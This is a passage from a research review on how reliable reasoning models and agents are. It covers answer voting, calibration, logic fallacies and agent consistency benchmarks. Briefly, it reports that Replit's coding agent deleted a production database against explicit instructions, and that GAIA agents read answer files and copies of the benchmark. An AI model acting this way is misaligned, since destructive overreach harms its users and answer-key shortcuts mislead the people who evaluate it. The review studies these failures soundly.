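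Agreement between repeated answers is a slightly worse sign of correctness for Qwen3 with thinking on, but still a good one. For Qwen3-8B, agreement scored 0.952 on MATH-500 with thinking off and 0.918 with it on. On the other benchmarks combined, it scored 0.869 and 0.805. The larger version showed similar drops. Agreement can also be misleading in chat models. Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is approximate because the data came from students' runs that did not record the exact model version.

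A second signal is the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to its answer as it wrote it. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined this with five other signals to predict which answers were right. For Qwen3-8B, a higher log-probability counted in an answer's favour with thinking off (a weight of +0.129) but against it with thinking on (−0.176). This is plausibly because the chain of thought has already settled on an answer before the model writes it out. The log-probability would then reflect how firmly the chain settled, which is a bad sign if it settled on the wrong answer.

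The evidence for the reversal is limited. At 32 billion parameters, the weight was negative both with thinking (−0.379) and without it (−0.080). Althoubi also fitted the formula only once per model. Each weight measures only what log-probability adds once the other signals are known, so a negative weight doesn't prove that answers with a high log-probability are wrong more often overall.

The milder claim that log-probability is a less useful signal in reasoning models has better support. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares log-probability with the confidence that models state in words. In four models without reasoning, log-probability predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran attributes the change to uncertainty being spread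 along the chain of thought, where the probability of a single answer token can't capture it.

The length of the chain of thought also helps predict whether an answer is correct, because models tend to write more on problems they find hard. An earlier study by Devic and colleagues concluded that length is useful because of reasoning training, but Althoubi's results contradict that explanation. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, and Gemma 3 27B, a chat model, had the highest score. The format of the test mattered more, with AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Once Althoubi accounted for length, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" did no better than chance for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, though it had seemed to work before that adjustment.

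Signals like these could improve voting by giving more weight to answers that look reliable. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this on eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. None beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about 14. The weighted vote matched the plain one in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could make little difference. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so a very small benefit is possible.

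This agrees with the original 2022 study, in which weighting PaLM's votes by the probability of each reasoning chain gave 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. PaLM assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong chains.

### Two reliability methods, reproduced

RPC, a more elaborate weighting method, had appeared to do better. It weights each vote by the probability of its chain and discards a group of improbable chains before counting. Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, reran it on competition mathematics using its developers' released code and sampled chains. Average accuracy was 26.15%, compared with 26.11% in the original paper and 24.82% for plain voting. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether newly sampled chains would give the same result.

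The gain did not clearly transfer. Cho and Kweon applied RPC to Qwen3-8B on seven other tasks, including legal questions and writing database queries, and found no significant difference from plain voting on any of them. On database queries with 32 samples, RPC scored 2.5 percentage points higher than plain voting, a difference of two questions out of 80. When they enlarged the test to 200 questions, RPC scored 0.25 points lower. They changed both the model and the tasks, so the results don't show which change mattered. The tests were also too small to detect a gain as small as the original one.

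The second method, LCF, alters a model's internal activations to make it favour logically valid conclusions. Its developers released no code, so Cho and Kweon rebuilt it from the description and tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much more probability each model gave to the valid option. This margin rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 6.1 to 7.8, which could be due to chance. It fell significantly for Llama 2, from 10.5 to 2.4, and for Mistral, from 14.2 to 3.2. It fell slightly for the fourth model.

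These results are a reason not to rely on LCF, but they don't prove that the original version failed. The rebuilt version may differ in details that the paper left out. Its training examples were also unreliable. When Cho and Kweon had another model check a sample of the conclusions labelled valid, it accepted only 28% as strictly valid.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model for its confidence in an answer takes much less computation than sampling eight answers. The model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on every question and 70% of its answers are right, its calibration error is 0.20.

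*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. It compared six reasoning models with their chat counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On the quiz questions in TriviaQA, for example, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for GLM-4, although their accuracy was almost the same.

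The comparison of Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off should have been the most informative of the six. But in the paper's main tables, the figures with thinking on are identical to those for another model, QwQ, in every column. This looks like a copying mistake, so those figures can't be used as evidence.

Two other experiments provide better evidence that thinking itself improves calibration. In the first, Yoon and colleagues took a distilled DeepSeek model's chains of thought and removed the places where it considered alternatives or went back on a step. Its accuracy on TriviaQA stayed about the same, but its calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161. In the second, they showed chat models three examples of this kind of thinking, and GLM-4's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

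Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a Gemini model, and found that their stated confidence in wrong answers was often above 85%. The effect of more reasoning on calibration depended on whether it improved accuracy. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and reduced the calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, where extra reasoning adds little knowledge, accuracy barely rose and calibration got worse.

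Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, the calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because every answer in this set is wrong, any increase in confidence raises the error, even if the same increase is justified on the test as a whole. The SimpleQA result is stronger evidence of harm because it includes right answers too.

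The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yoon and colleagues show that reasoning models are better calibrated than similar chat models, while Mei and colleagues show that reasoning models are still overconfident but do not compare them with matched chat models. Yoon and colleagues also found that their reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%, and that forcing them to think for longer did not reliably improve calibration.

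*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that answers with longer reasoning chains tended to be less accurate and have lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. This is compatible with Mei and colleagues' results, because when a model writes a long chain unprompted, the question is often hard, whereas a higher effort setting lengthens chains on easy questions too.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and calibration got worse. So perhaps reward training makes a model too confident in general, while a chain of thought helps it identify doubtful answers. Testing this would require measuring one model's stated confidence before and after such training, with thinking on and off each time.

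Rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to state its confidence accurately, because a right answer earns the same reward at any level of confidence. One remedy is to add a penalty equal to (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.27 if it always claims 95% confidence and 0.21 if it claims 70%, so stating its confidence accurately earns a lower penalty. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that training a model's confidence separately improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks after adding a training stage for confidence. Both papers date from September 2026 and still treat overconfidence in reasoning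 models as an unsolved problem. Overconfidence matters most where software acts on the stated confidence, for example when agents rate their own success.

Kumaran questions whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of correctness. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, and later had to decide whether to show that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median gap in AUROC was 0.13 for four models without reasoning and 0.16 for four with it, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

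Stated confidence could predict whether a model withholds an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence perfectly predicts its decision, however poor its estimates are. To check whether this explained the gap, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness no better than chance. This check is less convincing for reasoning models, because log-probability is such a weak predictor of whether their answers are right.

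## Logic problems: which kinds of mistake remain

Qwen3's wrong answers were more often identical when it reasoned at length, so its remaining mistakes are probably not just random slips. Reasoning training may reduce every kind of mistake by about the same amount, or it may remove some kinds and leave others. Anyone who checks a model's work needs to know which, because misread rules and tempting fallacies require different checks.

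### Fallacies that people also commit

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

In experiments, about 60% of people say yes. The right answer is no, because John might have the queen and someone else the jack, and Sally could still have a king. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), people treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers, and they drop one too early because Sally's king matches part of the other.

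Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used software based on this theory to generate 383 problems, each meant to provoke a particular fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. In one problem, the premises were that moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, and that asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, told to answer immediately, concluded that moon 2 is visible. But the first premise is always true, so it doesn't show which of the two is visible.

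The share of a model's wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy tended to be higher for models rated higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' replies. The rank correlation was a modest 0.36.

The share of a model's errors that are human-like fallacies can rise even as the model improves. Suppose an older model gets 60 out of 100 problems wrong, and 18 of those wrong answers are fallacies. Its successor gets 20 wrong, and 10 of those are fallacies. The successor commits fewer fallacies, but their share of its errors has risen from 30% to 50% because its other errors fell faster, from 42 to 10.

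Richardson and colleagues found no such improvement. The models got 40.6% of the problems right on average, and accuracy was unrelated to their Arena ratings. The scoring may be partly responsible, because a reply that nothing follows appears to count as correct. A model that rarely draws conclusions could therefore outscore a more capable one.

Reversing the order of the premises often helps people avoid these fallacies, and it significantly reduced them in 27 of the 38 models. This supports the comparison with human reasoning, though it doesn't show that models and people make these mistakes for the same reason.

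Most of the 38 models were chat models, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effects of reasoning training. The published results include only one dedicated reasoning model, o1-mini. The reported significance tests imply that it gave the predicted fallacy only about twice, compared with about 65 times for the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. One small model is not much evidence, but reasoning training may remove these fallacies far more effectively than general improvements in chat models did.

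### Formal rules and everyday inference

Some inferences are valid in textbook logic but sound wrong. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so "2 + 2 is not 5" implies "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people would reject this inference because the car has nothing to do with the sum. Other inferences sound right but are not formally valid. Someone who hears "you may have cake or fruit" will assume they may have cake, but this doesn't follow in standard logics of permission.

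In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 problems for each of ten patterns of inference and asked models whether each conclusion followed. When formal logic and everyday judgment agreed, the reasoning models gave the expected answer every time. The table shows how often, in percent, models gave the everyday answer when the two disagreed. The researchers told the chat models, marked with an asterisk, to reason step by step.

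| Model | Formally valid but sounds wrong | Sounds right but formally invalid |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3 | 25.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.5 | 12.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 22.5 | 34.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct* | 42.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 2.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 Instruct* | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B* | 25.0 | 92.9 |

The two Olmo models share a base model, as do the two Qwen3 models, so later training probably explains the differences within each pair. Writing out the working does not fully explain these differences. When instructed to work step by step, the chat models accepted fewer inferences like the one about cake, but they also rejected more valid inferences that sound wrong. They became stricter in general, whereas the reasoning models followed the formal rule in both cases.

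Instructions only partly changed the reasoning models' answers. Ozeki and colleagues subtracted the share of everyday answers from the share of formal ones on the 120 disputed problems, so +1 means always formal and −1 means always everyday. With no guidance, gpt-oss-120b scored +0.75. It scored −0.01, almost an even split, when told to consider what people would naturally infer, and +0.97 when told to use strict formal logic. Qwen3 Thinking moved further with the everyday instruction, from +0.45 to −0.52.

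The formal answers are hard to call errors when the prompt only asks whether one statement "follows from" another, because a logic exam would use the same wording. The case for calling them errors is stronger when the prompt asks for the natural inference and gpt-oss-120b still gives the formal answer about half the time. But this depends on the everyday labels, which the researchers did not test on people at scale, and some of them are debatable. For example, one label says that "you may take the train" implies that you may also not take it, and a careful reader might not assume that. Part of the gap between −0.5 and −1 could therefore be reasonable disagreement.

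### Misread rules and failed searches

A Petri net is a diagram used to model systems such as factories and communication networks. It has places that hold tokens, and transitions that move them. If a transition takes one token each from places 1 and 2 and puts one in place 3, it can fire only when places 1 and 2 both have a token. These rules resemble the preconditions and effects in planning tasks.

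*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about such nets, including the fewest firings needed to collect a given number of tokens, how many different states the net can reach within a set number of firings, and whether it can get stuck. More reasoning helped a great deal. On the hardest level, where random guessing would score about 25%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium effort, 59.8% at high and 77.8% at the highest setting.

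The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol itself examine 2,960 failures from 36 combinations of model and effort setting, and label the earliest mistake in each. The main types were:

- misreading or misapplying the net's rules, such as missing a connection or miscounting tokens
- overlooking a relevant sequence of firings
- drawing an invalid conclusion about the whole net
- miscounting or wrongly comparing results that were otherwise sound

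The number of rule mistakes in the sample stayed fairly stable as effort increased, while the other three types became less common. Koussios and colleagues think this suggests that extra effort helps more with search and inference than with low-level bookkeeping.

Rule mistakes probably also became rarer at higher effort, even though their number in the sample stayed stable. The researchers took at most three failures from each combination of model setting, difficulty, task and answer type. On the hardest state-counting questions, GPT-5.6 Sol got about 349 of 400 wrong at medium effort and 55 at the highest, yet each setting could contribute only three failures to the sample. The sample therefore supports only the narrower claim that rule mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

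The answers themselves are better evidence of rule mistakes. When asked for the fewest firings needed, models consistently gave numbers that were too low. Overlooking a shorter route would make the answer too high. No valid sequence has fewer firings than the true minimum, so a model that gives a lower number must have broken a rule, miscounted or guessed.

Four models also did better on the hardest level when the prompt described the net in a longer, more explicit format, averaging 36.5% compared with 29.9% for a compact list of connections. Scores improved most on the question about the fewest firings, where rule mistakes were most common. A clearer description might also make searching easier, so the gain can't be attributed to fewer misreadings alone, but it does suggest that part of the difficulty is keeping track of the net.

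Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to think step by step did not make up for turning off its reasoning mode. It scored 25.7% on a sample of the questions, about the same as guessing. It sometimes wrote explanations as long as its usual reasoning, but it often stated intermediate counts without working them out.

### Faulty working and correct answers

A model can also make a mistake while working through a problem and still answer correctly. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking models with instruct models, its name for chat models without reasoning training. It tested 15 models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours and failures in 15,282 replies.

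One failure was after-the-fact justification, in which a model settles on an answer and then builds reasoning to support it. The researchers also measured recovery, the share of replies with at least one failure that still reached the correct answer. The table gives percentages for instruct models first, then thinking models. The first three benchmarks include images.

| Benchmark | Invalid logical step | After-the-fact justification | Recovery | Accuracy |
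|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 72.7 → 77.6 | 61.2 → 79.1 | 8.4 → 23.0 | 29.7 → 36.5 |
| MathVista | 55.3 → 31.9 | 48.7 → 35.1 | 47.5 → 45.9 | 66.6 → 77.5 |
| MMMU | 53.1 → 44.6 | 51.7 → 47.9 | 33.8 → 32.9 | 52.4 → 59.2 |
| LogiQA2 | 44.4 → 39.7 | 34.8 → 33.1 | 24.5 → 11.1 | 58.4 → 54.1 |
| MATH-500 | 29.1 → 28.6 | 14.2 → 22.9 | 17.8 → 40.8 | 74.3 → 81.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.4 → 51.1 | 23.2 → 40.0 | 6.3 → 16.8 | 51.5 → 51.4 |

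After-the-fact justification was more common in thinking models on three benchmarks and less common on the other three. MMLU-Pro is the most informative because both groups had almost the same accuracy, so the difference can't come from one group getting more questions right. On that benchmark, the thinking models had more invalid steps and much more after-the-fact justification, but fewer factual errors (26.1% against 29.7%). Some of the increase may only reflect longer replies, which give the judge more text to find faults in.

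The higher recovery rates on three of the benchmarks suggest that thinking models are better at correcting themselves. On MATH-500, they corrected themselves in 54.6% of replies, compared with 12.5% for instruct models. Among replies with a failure, those with a self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end correctly.

However, a "recovery" in this study doesn't always mean that the model corrected a mistake. The researchers' list of failures includes lucky guesses, which they define as correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. Every lucky guess therefore counts as a recovery, even if the model never noticed a mistake. On MATH-500, 7.9% of the thinking models' replies were lucky guesses. The published rates imply that about 12% of their replies were recoveries, so lucky guesses made up roughly two-thirds of the recoveries.

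Models can learn the habit of self-correction without reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues also tested two Olmo 3 models that, after base training, had so far learned only from worked examples. The one trained on long chains of thought corrected itself in 34.5% of replies, and the other in 1.0%.

### Answers that never arrive

Reasoning can also introduce a failure that has little to do with logic, in which the model stops before giving a complete answer. For *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) collected Korean exam questions with images and compared the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-VL-32B. On mathematics and statistics, the thinking version scored 49.9% and the instruct version 43.9%. The researchers then inspected 25 questions that only the instruct version had answered correctly. In 18 of them (72%), the thinking version stopped before giving a complete answer,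 often after finding a plausible approach.

In the engineering and natural science reversals, by contrast, the thinking version more often misidentified the situation early, for example by mistaking one type of device for another, and then built a coherent solution to the wrong problem.

With only 25 cases, the true share of unfinished answers in mathematics could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 86%. This share also covers only the reversals, not all the thinking version's errors. Unfinished answers may be easier to fix than faulty logic, particularly if a limit on output length caused them. On questions with several parts, though, the thinking version was better at supplying every part.

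### Deciding what kind of mistake it is

People usually agree on whether a model's answer is wrong, but they agree much less on how the model reasoned. When Lee and colleagues had three annotators mark 600 replies as correct or incorrect, agreement ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, depending on the model. Ozeki and colleagues had two annotators label the reasoning in Qwen3's replies as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.29 for the thinking model and 0.15 for the instruct model. When the researchers instead derived the labels from explicit signals, such as a stated logical rule, kappa rose to 0.48 for the thinking model but only 0.19 for the instruct model.

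Model judges agree somewhat better with one another, but they can share a bias. In the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, the average kappa between GPT-4o and three other judges was 0.46 to 0.56. A manual check matched 95.1% of GPT-4o's decisions, but it covered six behaviours, such as self-correction, not the failure types in the table.

GPT-4o also saw the official answer before labelling each reply, which may have affected its judgment. One label was for confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning. On the text benchmarks, GPT-4o gave this label to 84.7% of correct replies and 0.6% of wrong ones, although a wrong answer offered with suitable doubt should also qualify. Knowing that an answer was wrong could also have made GPT-4o more likely to find an invalid step. Having GPT-4o relabel the same replies without the official answers would show how much seeing them affected the labels.

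## Agents: consistency and robustness over two years of releases

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by looking up a booking, changing it and issuing a refund. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them, whereas most of the tests covered so far end with an answer that someone can check before using it. Developers usually report an agent's average success rate, the share of a set of tasks that it completes.

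Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Suppose agent A always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, while agent B completes each of the ten tasks 80% of the time. A company could give A's two hard tasks to a person, but with B it couldn't predict which task would fail. The chance that B completes a given task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Unexpected behaviour on a second run can also cause harm, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives duplicate emails and conflicting calendar events as examples.

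### Fifteen models, five runs per task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and a program compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files or running code, and the study used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. Each agent attempted every task five times.

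The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the study tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same | Five identical runs |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives small changes | Paraphrased instructions, new data formats, simulated tool failures |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches success | A rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
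| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | GPT-4o reviewed the record of each run |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that making models more capable does not automatically make them reliable.

### How the consistency score works

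The most important measure of consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time. The score for a task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Share of runs that succeed | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 |

Agent A therefore scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36, which captures the difference between them well. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. This is right in one sense, because an agent that always solves some tasks and always fails the others, as A does, can score 1 at almost any level of accuracy.

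But accuracy limits how low the score can go. An agent that succeeds half the time could score anything from 0 to 1, while one that succeeds 80% of the time can't score below 0.36. An agent that fails every task on every run scores 1.

An agent can therefore get better at its tasks and still score lower on consistency. Suppose an old agent solves the same five tasks out of ten on every run and never solves the other five. Its successor still solves the first five every time and solves each of the others 80% of the time. Accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but consistency falls from 1 to (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.68. The expected share of tasks solved on all five runs rises from 50% to 66%.

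In the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton research group's online table of results, outcome consistency was high at both ends of the accuracy range and lowest in the middle, much as one would expect from the formula. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded 16.7% of the time and had the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80. The agent with the lowest consistency, 0.55, had an accuracy of 50.3%. The four most accurate agents, at 75% to 80%, had consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87.

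Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but smaller models also have more tasks that they always fail, and each of those gets a consistency score of 1. The researchers use consistent failure to explain a related result, that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

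Capable models do better on a different measure of consistency. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted how many different sequences of actions an agent used when it repeated a task. Across 8,000 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate model and the most consistent, with an average of 2.3 sequences per task, while Llama 3.1 70B used 4.2. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. Part of this gap exists because agents are both more accurate and more consistent on easy tasks. On easy tasks alone, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and about zero for Claude, which was nearly always right. Some agents also repeated the same wrong behaviour, much as Qwen3's wrong answers often coincided when researchers put its answers to a vote.

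Some of the lack of progress in consistency may also come from extra randomness in the newer models' settings. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so that only small computational differences could change the result. Reasoning models don't offer this option, so they ran at their default settings, which may include random sampling. By the study's classification, only one of the five models from 2024 was a reasoning model, compared with five of the ten later ones.

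### Results by dimension

Run-to-run consistency improved little. All the models sometimes failed tasks that they could solve. They also tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, which matters if something interrupts the agent halfway. For example, an interrupted agent that charges a customer's card before checking the stock may leave the order in a different state from one that checks first. Costs also varied widely between repeated runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

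**Predictability.** Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, all models were still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved somewhat.

A well-calibrated agent may still not help a user decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its successes and failures the same rating. Rabanser and colleagues measured discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

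The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level. Most models' confidence there was still unrelated to which tasks they had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could identify their failures to a modest degree. On GAIA, most models already had some of this ability. The most accurate agent in Princeton's table, at 80.0%, had an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

**Robustness.** Most models handled changed data formats and simulated tool failures well, but did worse when instructions were paraphrased. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, rewording each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One question about the population of the French capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The newest models generally did somewhat better on these versions, and most of the leading ones lost little accuracy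 on τ-bench. Several models lost much more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to different websites.

The good results on tool failures are weak evidence, because the test was probably very mild. The software introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it retried each faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see an error only if all three retries failed, which would happen in 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

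**Safety.** The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging could obscure rare but disastrous failures. They cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. GPT-4o judged the violations and their severity, and the researchers acknowledge that a model judge has reliability problems of its own.

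Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but by less than their advantage in accuracy would suggest. They did not score significantly higher on consistency in τ-bench or on predictability in GAIA. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups also differ in age, size and developer. Only GPT-5.2 comes close to a comparison of the same weights with and without reasoning, because the study ran it both at medium reasoning effort and in a version it classed as non-reasoning. The grouping is also debatable, since the study classes Gemini 2.5 Flash as "efficient" even though it can reason.

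### Corrections and small samples

The first version of the study calculated outcome consistency incorrectly because it used the variance formula for estimating a larger population from a sample. With five runs, this made the variance 25% too large, so any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software raised to zero. An agent that succeeded at a task four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times, and the overall consistency score was the share of tasks with five identical results.

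Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, which predates the correction, lists an outcome consistency of 0.538 on τ-bench, or 14 tasks out of 26. Under the corrected formula, each of the other 12 tasks would score either 0.04 or 0.36, putting the average between 0.56 and 0.70. The correction therefore raises the scores, but Princeton reports that the general trend held after it fixed the formula and added newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

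Using five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, its consistency score should be 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.20, because five runs can't split evenly and may by chance nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.

An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues based their results on the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and made the agents look better calibrated, because confident agents with correct solutions were no longer marked wrong due to errors in the answer key. It did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.

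On GAIA, agents had permission to read a file containing the official answer to each question, and in many cases they went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked both routes to the answers for the final version. They also added a missing component. Without it, the agent had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet, and a reader of the scores could easily have blamed the model.

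With only 26 tasks, an average consistency score on τ-bench has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 in either direction, so a small real improvement between two models could easily go unnoticed. Running more repetitions would not fully solve this, because the score also depends on which tasks happen to be chosen. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a method for carrying uncertainty from single attempts up to tasks and groups of tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the same four dimensions, warns that the ranking of agents changes with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

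Each benchmark also used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce quite different reliability profiles, and they plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, two scaffolds that many programmers use.

### Ten versions of one instruction

The effects of small changes in a request are easier to see in an experiment without tools. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. It added nine close variants of each prompt. Three rephrased it, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed a detail of the requirement or the task. A model passed a case only if it met the requirements in all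 ten versions.

| Model | Original prompt (%) | Original and three rephrasings (%) | All ten versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 78.4 |

A score that requires ten successes is nearly always lower than a score that requires one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, independent of the others, it would pass all ten 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures clustered on certain cases, as agent A's do.

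The size of the drop depended heavily on the requirement. For word counts, GPT-5 was right on 96.0% of individual prompts and passed all ten versions in 88.0% of cases. When it had to write entirely in capital letters, it fell from 80.4% to 44.0%. Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0% on word counts. Dong and colleagues suspect that models have trouble counting words because they process text as tokens.

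Only part of this drop reflects sensitivity to wording. One variant replaced "at least 400 words" with "around 450 words", which is a harder target. Rephrasing alone lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 percentage points, less than a third of its total drop. That is still more than GPT-5 lost on reworded mathematics problems, though the mathematics score did not require success on every version.

Ordinary randomness doesn't explain the whole effect either. When Dong and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the same prompt ten times with random sampling, it succeeded on all ten attempts in 85.6% of cases. It passed all ten variants in only 71.0% of cases, even with random sampling turned off.

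Dong and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of four models. More effort generally raised the share of cases passed in all ten versions, especially for GPT-5 mini, but lowered it for Qwen3-32B. Reasoning was not essential to a good result, since Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, did best among the open models.

### How much of the slow progress comes from the scoring

The two studies give opposite impressions of progress. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, the share of original prompts the model answered correctly rose by 34 percentage points, while the share of cases it passed in all ten versions rose by 50 points. Reliability therefore improved faster than accuracy on this measure. The tasks and models differ from those in the agent study, but the scoring also affects the comparison. When a model is already right most of the time, a small further gain on each prompt greatly increases its chance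 of passing all ten versions.

In the agent study, the overall score appears to be a simple average of consistency, predictability and robustness, judging by the figures in Princeton's table. Consistency can fall as accuracy rises, when an agent starts to solve tasks that it used to fail every time. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so it had little room to rise.

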